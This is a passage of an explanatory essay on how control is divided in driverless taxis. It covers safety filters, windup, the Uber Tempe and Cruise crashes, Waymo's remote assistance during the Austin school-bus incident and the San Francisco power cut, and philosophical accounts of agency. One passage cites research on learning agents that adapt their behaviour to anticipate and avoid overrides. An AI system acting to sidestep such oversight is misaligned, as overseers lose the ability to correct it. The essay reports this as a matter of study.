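This calculation assumes that the taxi's speed can change instantly. Suppose the gap has closed to 10 m, where the filter permits 11.25 m/s, and the car ahead crashes and stops instantly. The permitted speed drops immediately to 1.25 m/s. A real taxi braking at 6 m/s² would need 10.5 m to stop, so it would hit the other car at about 2.6 m/s. A filter for a real taxi has to account for the limits of its brakes.

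The designers' choice of rate determines how much freedom the planner has. At 0.5 per second, the filter would have allowed the request for 20 m/s. Even at that speed, if the other car held its speed, a taxi that can brake at 6 m/s² could wait more than a second before braking and still keep the 5 m minimum. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) is designed to avoid unnecessary caution by overriding a command only when a safe sequence of commands is unlikely to exist after it. A filter that waits longer to intervene has to correct more abruptly.

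Hobbs and colleagues point out that a filter doesn't depend on how the main controller works. Engineers can verify the filter once and then replace the main controller without repeating the proof. However, the proof holds only as far as the filter's model matches the real vehicle.

Other designs fall between a filter and a switch. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) multiplies each controller's command by a weight and adds the results. Ordinary Simplex is the special case in which the weights are 1 and 0. Intermediate weights avoid a sudden change of command, but a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe, as in the tree example. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) proves that its method of mixing a backup command with the requested one is safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from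 Design-Time Identification* (2026) still favours Simplex for systems with little computing power, because mixtures are difficult to certify and filters can chatter, or switch rapidly between commands.

### Error that builds up in the background

Many controllers keep a running total of their error and push harder as it grows. This is called integral action, and it lets cruise control reach its exact target speed even on a hill. It causes problems when another controller is in charge.

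Suppose a cruise control has a target of 20 m/s, but the taxi is stuck behind a car at 10 m/s and a low selector is forwarding the distance controller's request. The cruise control still measures an error of 10 m/s and adds it up over time, reaching a total of 300 m after 30 seconds. When the other car turns off, the cruise control takes over and opens the throttle far too wide. The taxi would have to travel at 25 m/s for a minute to cancel the total.

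Engineers call this windup. It also occurs when a throttle or valve reaches its limit. *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026) lists overshoot and slow recovery among the effects. iamechatronics' *Limit, Selector, and Override Controls* describes one remedy, which is to stop the running total whenever a limit takes effect. Control Global's *The pitfalls and promise of override strategies* recommends integral tracking, in which the idle controller continually adjusts its total to match the command in use.

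Both remedies give the idle controller information about whether its commands are taking effect. Brooks's lowest layer could run "unaware" of the layers above because it mostly reacted to current sonar readings and kept no such running total.

### Controllers that work against each other

Two controllers can also each work correctly and still cancel each other's effects. If a furnace runs whenever a house is below 21°C and an air conditioner runs whenever it is above 19°C, both may run all day while the temperature stays between the two targets. Setting them to run in temperature ranges that don't overlap solves the problem. In a taxi, a speed controller may open the throttle further as another program applies the brakes, unless the arbitration rule closes the throttle first.

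Brooks's robot sometimes stopped for a similar reason. When a sonar error gave it a goal on the far side of a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled. Another module detected that the robot was idle and started searching for a new route, so the conflict didn't last.

Safety filters can create the same kind of trap. Suppose a robot's goal is directly behind a pillar and its main controller always heads straight for the goal. When the robot reaches the edge of the forbidden area around the pillar, the filter makes the smallest change that keeps it safe, which is to stop. The main controller would have reached the goal without the pillar, and the filter has prevented a collision, but together they leave the robot stuck. *Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems* (2024) studies these unwanted resting points, and *Safe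 Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that some can attract the system, so a small nudge won't free it. A proof that a filter is safe therefore doesn't show that the robot will finish its task.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system installed and a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

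| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | The system detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | It reclassifies her repeatedly and doesn't predict that she will enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It predicts a collision and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ends, and it sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
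| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The Volvo's own automatic emergency brake switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, which kept the two controllers from conflicting. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals. Also, Volvo's engineers hadn't designed the brake module to decide which command had priority if both systems requested braking.

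Volvo later simulated what its brake would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The brake avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This is evidence that the brake would have helped, but 17 out of 20 isn't a probability of survival. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian.

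Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system suppressed braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, and otherwise to sound an alert and slow gradually.

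Removing the delay alone would have made little difference. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the woman when the delay began. Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, and with that limit, braking immediately would still have led to an impact at 30 mph or more. With the higher limit that Uber adopted after the crash, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. The system's failure to recognise the danger for more than four seconds mattered more. It discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, and its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

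The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, and found that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety redundancy. When testing resumed in December 2018, Volvo's automatic braking stayed enabled. Uber had changed its radar frequency, removed the delay, and worked with Volvo on a rule that gives priority to one system or the other depending on the circumstances.

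### Limiting another controller or sharing its work

Parallel controllers share the work only if none can change what another's commands achieve. A steering controller and a speed controller nearly meet this condition on a dry, straight road. On a wet bend, hard braking uses up grip that the tyres need for steering, so each controller can restrict what the other achieves. Identical computers that vote also share the work, since they all work toward the same result by the same rule.

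One controller limits another if removing the first would change the effect of some request the second could make. The following-distance filter limits the planner because, without it, the planner could travel at 20 m/s. This is true even when the planner requests 12 m/s and the filter changes nothing. The planner can still choose freely among speeds up to 15 m/s, much as it could if a supervisor vetoed anything faster.

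The arbitration rule determines which controllers can limit the others. With fixed priority, the higher-ranking controller limits the lower-ranking one. With a low selector, every controller can slow the car, and none can make it go faster than the others allow. When the rule adds commands together, each controller can oppose the others, and the one that can apply the most force has the most influence.

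The Tempe operator could override Uber's system at any time by braking, steering or accelerating, so by this test she limited it. But she looked away for five of the last six seconds before the crash, and during that time her power to override placed no practical limit on the system. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

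## Who decides what a driverless taxi does?

In a driverless taxi, the passenger chooses the destination, the software chooses how to get there, and company staff can intervene remotely. Companies describe these interventions as advice, but what the taxi does can depend on them. Federal investigators have described a taxi that passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. During a city-wide power cut, some taxis stood at junctions because they received no answer. Who decides at each point in a trip depends on who sets the goal, whose model of the world the car relies on, and who can overrule the car.

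### Three layers in 2007

These questions were easier to answer for Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe that Carnegie Mellon University's Tartan Racing team converted to drive itself. In November 2007, Boss won the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars that DARPA, the US defence research agency, held over 85 km of roads with moving traffic.

Boss planned in three layers. The mission layer chose which streets to take. The behavioural layer decided when to change lanes, whose turn it was at a junction and how to recover when the car got stuck. The motion layer chose a path that avoided obstacles. All three layers relied on the same description of the surroundings, which combined a map with sensor data.

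DARPA set Boss's goal by giving the team a list of checkpoints. The car held the world model, although much of the map came from DARPA. DARPA's staff could stop any car by radio, but they didn't help the cars interpret their sensor data. If Boss's sensor data didn't show whether a road was blocked, its behavioural layer had to handle the problem without human help.

### One trip today

A present-day taxi can ask for help. Suppose a passenger books a ride across San Francisco, and on the way the taxi meets an unlit traffic light, a collision and a city-wide emergency. This table simplifies what Waymo, which runs the largest of the US services discussed here, has told legislators and regulators:

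| Event | Who sets the goal | Whose world model | Who can overrule the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | The passenger | The company's map and fleet records | The company, by refusing the trip |
| Ordinary driving | The car's software, within the passenger's goal | The car's | Other software on board |
| Unlit traffic light | As before | The car's, plus a remote assistant's answer | The assistant, by withholding confirmation |
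| Collision | A rule that engineers wrote in advance | The car's | Remote staff, if they connect in time |
| City-wide emergency | The company, which tells its cars to park | The company's, with reports from the city | Police and firefighters, who can move the car by hand |

The taxi pursues the passenger's goal only as long as the company accepts it. Regulators have power over the company because they can suspend its permit and stop all its cars at once. But none of these people chooses when the taxi brakes or how far it turns the wheel.

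### Do learned models remove the layers?

Programmers wrote most of Boss's driving rules by hand. In December 2025, Waymo described its current software as a large learned model with several parts. One part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) for quick reactions. Another, a model trained on images and language, interprets unusual scenes. A third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do, map the road and generate paths for the car. Engineers can train the parts together, so correcting an error in the final path during training can also change how the model interprets sensor data. According to Waymo, a separate onboard program checks the paths.

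This merges much of what Boss's designers kept apart. It removes a layer if one controller can no longer limit another. Boss's behavioural layer sent the motion layer a goal, and an engineer could change that goal and watch the result. If one network turns images directly into a path, it may have no such command to change. The network may still work out which lane to use before it works out how to steer, but the layers no longer exist as separate controllers, and the work they did is hidden inside a single one.

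Waymo's description suggests that the layers of control have only partly merged. The program that checks paths can still limit the learned model, much as a safety filter limits a planner. The company still assigns trips, and other controllers still turn the chosen path into steering and braking. A remote assistant can answer a question about a traffic light only if the software can send the question and use the reply, so at least that part of the car's model of its surroundings has to be available outside the neural network.

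It is harder to find out what went wrong when the layers of control are hidden. In 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, was involved in a crash. Its software recorded classifications separately, so investigators could establish when the car stopped classifying a woman as a pedestrian. If the layers had been fully merged into one network, investigators would have had to infer this from the network's internal activity.

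### What counts as driving

The usual vocabulary for these divisions comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering organisation SAE International. It defines the dynamic driving task as the moment-to-moment work of driving, including steering, braking and watching the road. Choosing a destination isn't part of this task, so a taxi can do all of its own driving even if people decide where it goes.

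J3016 has six levels. At levels 0 to 2, a human drives or supervises constantly, although the car may help with steering and speed. At level 3 the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over when it asks. At level 4 no human needs to take over, because the system also handles the fallback, which is the response to a failure or to conditions it can't drive in. A level 4 car can drive only within its operational design domain, which might be limited to certain streets, speeds and weather. Level 5 is similar but has no such restriction. Waymo describes its system as level 4.

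Fallback usually ends in a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the side of the road. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading, because the standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk need not be as low as possible, so a car that stops in front of a fire station could qualify.

J3016 also separates remote assistance, which is limited to information or advice, from remote driving, in which a distant person performs some or all of the driving task in real time. Identifying an object for the car is clearly assistance, and steering the car with a wheel in a distant office is clearly driving. Drawing a path for the car to follow is harder to classify, because the assistant chooses where the car goes for the next few metres while the car still controls its speed and watches for obstacles.

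### What the law tests

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, rather than a person, controls it, and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must have a feature designed to let it travel this way and be able to do so safely and legally. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

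A taxi that waits at a junction for a remote assistant's confirmation could still be travelling autonomously under the Act's definition, because its equipment controls it and the assistant isn't watching for emergencies. Yet the taxi may be unable to proceed without this outside intervention. The definition helps decide who is responsible for a sudden failure to brake, but it doesn't measure how much help the taxi needs.

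Oddly, a car can also meet the monitoring condition because its human supervisor stops paying attention. If the Tempe operator's inattention meant that nobody was monitoring the car, the car met the condition while she looked at her phone. The further requirement that a vehicle be able to drive safely and legally prevents a test car from counting as self-driving just because its supervisor is negligent.

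California law defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without a human's active physical control or monitoring. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars, and its Public Utilities Commission regulates paid rides. The US federal government collects crash reports, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found no federal standards for remote assistance.

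The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty that the United States hasn't joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment that took effect in 2022 allows an automated driving system to meet this requirement if it complies with national rules for the vehicle's technology and operation. This lets each country decide how much remote help a vehicle can receive and still count as having no human driver.

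### What remote assistants do

Most of what we know about remote assistance comes from the companies themselves. Senator Markey questioned seven of them in February 2026. In their replies, Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox described the following powers (Aurora runs driverless trucks, not taxis):

| Company | What remote staff may do | May they drive? |
|---|---|---|
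| Aurora | Give information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest choices, or approve ones the car proposes | No |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest a path, direct the car to move or stop | No |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | No |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car forward or back | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | No, but see below |
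| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No |

Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get it out of a lane on a fast road. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training and has no remote drivers. But the employee would choose when the car moved and roughly in which direction, so using the tool would be close to low-speed remote driving.

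All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their cars need help. Waymo said only that requests per mile have fallen over time, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The mix of requests has changed, but these percentages don't show how many there are.

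Waymo was more open about staffing. In *Advice, not control* (2026), it reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. About half the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

These figures also imply a limit on how much help an average trip can receive. Seventy people on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 106 seconds for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips. If a typical answer took ten seconds, assistants could give at most about ten answers per trip on average. The real number is probably much lower, since assistants also wait between requests and check whether cars are clean. But the staffing figures alone don't show whether a taxi needs help on every trip or only rarely.

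### A car can reject a path more easily than a fact

All seven companies say their vehicles won't follow unsafe advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The claim is plausible for suggested paths, because the car can compare them with what its sensors detect.

An answer is harder for a car to reject when the car requested it because it was uncertain. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that was carrying no passengers in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while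 the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles, apparently with human drivers, also passed the bus.

The senator's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurances, and it does, but only for certain kinds of advice. The assistant gave the car false information, and the car's own planner then chose the path. The assistant didn't set a target, forbid an action or replace a command. A rule against unsafe paths offers little protection here, because the path looks safe if the bus isn't loading children. The car could have kept waiting if its own evidence for a school bus had been strong enough, but then it would have had less reason to ask the assistant.

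Old software alone doesn't explain the mistake. A month earlier, Waymo had told federal regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update, after reports of its cars passing school buses. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that another of its cars illegally passed a bus in Austin on 25 March. In the first case, a person had answered the car's request for help, so a software update might not have prevented the mistake unless it also changed when the car asks for help or how far it relies on the reply.

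### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against a signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped and then moved off again with her underneath. Cruise, which belonged mainly to General Motors, commissioned two investigations, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both with California's Public Utilities Commission. Koopman combined their timelines:

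| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car, a Nissan, hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 m from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The taxi, at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over |
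| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that it is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | Spinning wheels trigger a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 6 m |

The taxi had been tracking the woman and the Nissan, and it predicted where each would go. It compared both paths with its own but not with each other, so it didn't anticipate the first collision even though it had the information to do so.

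Exponent found that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the woman, but the taxi could have if it had started braking as soon as she landed in its lane. The findings differ because computers can react faster than people. Koopman argues that companies that advertise superhuman reactions can't ask to be judged by human ones.

The car's behaviour after the impact is harder to excuse. The collision detector registered a side impact, so the software applied its rule for such cases, which was to pull over to the kerb. That is sensible after a side impact, but with a person under the car, the safe choice was to stay still. The car followed its engineers' rule using a false model of what had happened. Nobody at Cruise chose to drag the woman, and no layer of control departed from its instructions from the layer above. Her feet and lower legs were visible in a side camera's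 view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

Remote staff had no practical chance to prevent this, because the taxi was stationary for only about a twentieth of a second. Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. The dragging might have continued for about 30 m if the wheels hadn't started to slip. Even then, the car was responding to a problem with its own movement and still hadn't recognised the woman.

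A Waymo car that hit a pupil at low speed in Santa Monica behaved differently. The child had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car braked to a stop in its lane, and a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed it to the kerb. However, Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a detected collision with or without human confirmation. The car's behaviour in Santa Monica may have depended on details of the collision, so it isn't good evidence that a Waymo car would always wait for a person's direction before pulling over.

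California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash. It accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise said it had played the full video. The law firm concluded that Cruise probably had, or had tried to, but that connection problems may have kept officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise's staff hadn't mentioned the dragging. The department could stop every Cruise taxi in the state from operating without a driver, but it depended on the company for an accurate account of the crash to use that power well.

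### The San Francisco power cut

Requiring permission has its own dangers. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may also request confirmation from a remote assistant that it can go. Waymo (2026) said in a filing with the Public Utilities Commission that the car then waits until an assistant has dealt with the request.

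This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above usual and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5.55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and told its cars to park or return to their depots. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

A small shortage of assistants can cause long delays. Suppose the assistants available to the city can answer 60 requests a minute and the cars send 70. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait five minutes. In ordinary traffic, a small staff can serve a large fleet because cars request help for unrelated reasons, but during a power cut many cars need help with the same problem at the same time.

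Published accounts differ on how many taxis stalled. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo taxis did. But according to Waymo's filing, only 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per vehicle, some because of ordinary congestion. Waymo says the car drove on by itself after over 96% of the 1,593 stops. The remaining 4% would be about 63 stops, which matches the authority's count of at least 63 vehicles that people had to retrieve.

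The authority reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency chief said that her staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, including one that was on hold for 53 minutes. She also said that city responders had to move many of the stalled cars, whereas Waymo's filing mentions only two that the company knew of.

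"Advice, not control", the title of Waymo's account of remote assistance, doesn't describe this situation well. The cars controlled their own steering and brakes while they waited, and an assistant couldn't have driven them away. But the cars wouldn't cross without an answer, so the assistants had a veto over each crossing. On 20 December, the queue had the same effect as a long series of refusals, without any assistant having to decide to use that veto.

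Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in such requests, and a way to mark a district as having no power. With that information, cars can cross more dark junctions without asking for help, so each car becomes more autonomous in one sense. But the company also gains influence, because a single entry in its system changes how every car in the district interprets a dark signal. If someone marks the wrong district, many cars could make the same mistake at once.

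Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, said the power cut showed the need to regulate how companies use remote help, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A useful rule might require companies to specify what a car does when remote assistants don't answer. Aurora says its trucks would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox says it puts fewer taxis on the road when its assistants are too busy. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection to remote assistance. But a car waiting in a long queue for help still has its connection, and a car that has already reached a crowded junction may have nowhere to pull over.

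## Which layer, if any, is the agent?

In the driverless taxi, the manoeuvre planner has the best claim to be an agent, because it chooses actions by comparing their expected effects. The whole taxi is an agent too, since it contains the planner, but the speed controller and the emergency brake aren't. Other criteria give different answers, and by one of them the emergency brake is more of an agent than the planner.

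### Four criteria for one taxi

Suppose the parts work as follows. The speed controller multiplies the gap between target and measured speed by a fixed number. The emergency brake divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed and brakes hard if the result is below 1.5 seconds. No other part of the taxi can cancel the braking. The manoeuvre planner simulates several paths and picks the one with the lowest penalty. After each stop, it updates its estimate of how strongly the brakes can slow the taxi.

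A system is independent here if no other controller sets its targets, forbids its actions or replaces its commands. By the causal test, it adapts if changing the effects of its actions would change how it acts. The remaining criteria are whether it uses its own world model to choose actions and whether it has the authority to change its own control rule while running.

| Criterion | Speed controller | Emergency brake | Manoeuvre planner | Whole taxi |
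|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No: the planner sets its target | Yes | Partly: it receives a route, and the brake can override it | Mostly: a passenger sets the destination, and an assistant must confirm some moves |
| Adaptation | No | No | Yes, to changes it can measure | Yes, to changes it can measure |
| Own world model | No | No | Yes | Yes, though the company supplies the map |
| Runtime authority | None | None | Depends on what counts as part of its rule | Some: it can switch controllers at roadworks |

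The emergency brake is the most independent part of the taxi because its designers didn't want anything to interrupt it. But it can't adapt. If the taxi approaches a stationary lorry at 10 m/s, the emergency brake acts when the lorry is 15 m away. Brakes that slow the taxi by 6 m/s every second stop it in about 8 m. If wear halves their force, the taxi needs almost 17 m to stop, but the emergency brake still acts at 15 m, so the taxi hits the lorry at about 3 m/s.

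The brake uses division to make a crude prediction of the time until a collision if nothing changes. But it doesn't predict what braking would achieve, so it can't choose braking for its effects.

The speed controller fails all four criteria, although it looks adaptive when it opens the throttle on a hill. If a fault made opening the throttle slow the car, the controller would keep opening it, like the thermostat wired to a cooler.

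Whether the planner has runtime authority depends on whether its designers count the estimate of braking force as part of its rule or as another input. The taxi drives the same way in both cases, so the disagreement is only about how to classify the estimate.

The whole taxi is more independent than its planner because the route planner and the emergency brake are outside the planner but inside the taxi. When the emergency brake takes over, the taxi stops by reflex, not by choice. This doesn't disqualify the taxi as an agent, since people blink by reflex and are still agents.

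One could also call the planner the only agent and treat the rest of the taxi as its body. This description is useful to an engineer who wants to know why the taxi chose a path, because changing the planner's penalties changes its choices, while replacing one good speed controller with another changes very little. A pedestrian cares what the whole vehicle will do, and so has reason to call the whole taxi the agent. Both descriptions are accurate, as the discussion of reference frames suggests.

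### What each kind of supervision changes

Now suppose that the planner begins with none of these restrictions, and the company adds them one at a time:

| Addition | Independence | Adaptation | Own world model | Runtime authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto: an assistant must confirm any crossing of a solid line | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Set target: a dispatcher fixes when to reach the next junction | Falls | Unchanged if several paths meet the target | Unchanged | Falls if the planner used to set this target |
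| Override: the emergency brake can replace its command | Falls | Has no effect during the override | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Supplied map: the planner can't correct the company's map | Unchanged | Falls for changes missing from the map | Falls if ownership requires revision | Falls if the planner used to edit its map |

A target can be so specific that it leaves the planner with nothing to decide. If the dispatcher specified a position and speed for every tenth of a second, only one command might meet each target. The planner would then issue the same command even if an experimenter changed the consequences of driving that way. It would still have its model, and it would start comparing paths again once the dispatcher relaxed the target.

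During an override, the planner's commands do not affect the car. But a planner that knows about the emergency brake may act earlier, for example by leaving a larger gap so that the brake never engages. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that learning algorithms differ in whether they adapt to overrides in this way.

The supplied map is unusual because nobody intervenes in any particular action. If the company deletes a street, the taxi stops using it, just as it would under a ban. But a planner under a ban can still predict that the street would be quicker, whereas a planner with the edited map doesn't consider the street at all. The remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin similarly influenced the Waymo car through the information it received.

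### Does supervision reduce agency or only autonomy?

One reason to think that supervision reduces only autonomy is that its effects can disappear at once. If the assistant no longer has to confirm crossings, the planner can cross the next solid line without any change to its software, so it must already have had the capacity to choose that move.

Chai and Railton's seven-part profile of agency also supports this view. Although the profile includes autonomy, they use only the other six capacities, such as representation, decision-making and learning, to identify which systems have some agency. A veto on solid lines removes none of those six. Chai and Railton also call current AI systems agents, even though people set most of the systems' final goals.

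But they give a reason to expect that supervision will affect the other capacities over time. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. According to its developers, it played better as they removed human input. Chai and Railton infer that wider autonomy gave it more unfiltered feedback to learn from. Similarly, a planner that is never allowed to cross a solid line gets no feedback on its predictions about crossing. After several years, its model may be worse than an unsupervised planner's.

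This argument applies only to systems that learn from their own actions. It is also weaker for a taxi than for a chess program, because a taxi's mistakes can injure people and its designers can provide some of the missing experience in simulation.

### Control from inside

Babcock and McShea define agency as control of the self by the self, so they hold that outside control directly reduces it. They compare two swimmers who are both moving steadily away from a beach. A rip current carries one of them out, even though she swims against it. The other swims out to escape some noisy children. Only the second swimmer's own wishes control where she goes.

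They borrow Dennett's definition of control, in which A controls B if changes in A reliably lead to changes in B. Someone who throws dice causes the result but doesn't control it, because wanting a six doesn't reliably produce one. Agency therefore depends on whether the controlling part is inside the system. Systems with more levels of internal control generally have more agency, so a beetle has more than a bacterium.

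Agency then depends heavily on where the system's boundary lies. When the planner sets a speed, it controls the speed controller from outside, so the speed controller has little agency. The same command is internal to the taxi as a whole, so it adds to the taxi's agency. If a dispatcher directs the taxi, the taxi loses some agency, but a company that includes both has another level of internal control. On this view, supervision can move agency to a larger system instead of removing it altogether. Babcock and McShea similarly suggest that, for many kinds of behaviour, an ant colony may be the agent and each ant mainly a part of it.

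Babcock and McShea's account has some odd results. A bacterium that follows a trail of food has less agency than one that has lost the trail and may starve, because the food partly controls the first one's path. They accept this and argue that organisms do best when they give up some agency to their surroundings. By the same reasoning, a driverless taxi with its cameras covered would have more agency than one that responds to traffic. Babcock and McShea also grant a hurricane some agency because its rotating winds direct its eye.

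These results are easier to accept if the account is about autonomy, meaning how far a system's behaviour comes from inside it. Supervision reduces autonomy by definition. Agency can also mean that a system compares the effects of its actions, which the account doesn't measure. Supervision reduces agency in this sense only if it removes something the comparison needs, such as options, accurate information or feedback. For example, a veto on crossing solid lines removes one option, while a target for every tenth of a second removes nearly all of them.

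### Agents made of agents

If an ant colony and its ants can both be agents, one agent can be part of another. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit (2024) gives the examples of a corporation made up of departments and a state made up of citizens. He calls the larger agent a superagent and its parts subagents.

Kulveit decides whether a group qualifies as an agent by asking whether it is useful to take Dennett's intentional stance toward it. His essay is an edited conversation with the language model Claude, which suggested that an ant colony or a corporation would probably qualify and a crowd in a shopping mall would not. He is interested in systems where the stance is useful for both the whole and its parts.

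He argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of such systems, comparable to game theory for conflict and cooperation. It would have to represent superagents and subagents as the same kind of mathematical object, with something like goals and beliefs. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would fail, because a contract isn't an agent. A good theory would also have to describe conflicts between levels, including cases where a superagent gains agency by taking it from its subagents. We would need this to calculate how much agency a taxi company gains when it takes decisions away from its taxis. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that only the equivalent of 5 to 10 full-time researchers work on such questions.

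An objection to this approach is that describing a component as an agent is seldom useful. If we know the speed controller's rule, we learn nothing more by saying that it wants to reach its target, just as with the thermostat. Much the same may be true of minds. Saying that one part of a person wants cake and another wants to lose weight adds little to saying that she is undecided.

The objection is convincing for most of the taxi's parts but not for its planner. It is weak against companies, because their employees are agents whether or not the company is one. It matters more for Kulveit's suggestion that a single AI system might contain smaller agents, with one oriented toward helpfulness and another toward harmlessness. Researchers would have to show that describing these parts as agents predicts something that describing them as competing tendencies doesn't.

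A collection of agents also need not be an agent. A review posted with *Hierarchical Agency* illustrates this with a test it calls "extremely simplistic". Under this test, a choice can show intent if some combination of beliefs and wishes would make it better than every alternative. The review applies the test to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player can choose heads, choose tails or toss the coin. Tossing can be the best choice for a player who believes the opponent would anticipate a definite choice. But it can't be the best choice for the pair, because if both toss, the pair gets an average of the four possible results, which is never better than the best of the four. Each player can therefore have intent when the pair has none.

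This test can rule out some groups, but it is too easy to pass. Two strangers who both choose heads pass it, because the pair could have wanted two heads.

Even when a group counts as an agent, people can disagree about what kind of agent it is. *A Phylogeny of Agents* imagines a firm run entirely by AI systems. An observer could describe it as a market, a system that predicts its inputs, or a single device for maximising some quantity. The essay argues that the firm could count as aligned under one description and misaligned under another.

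### The model, the software or the pair

Software agents built on language models raise the same question about parts and wholes. A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can't send a payment or delete a file by itself. Engineers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, which they often call the runtime.

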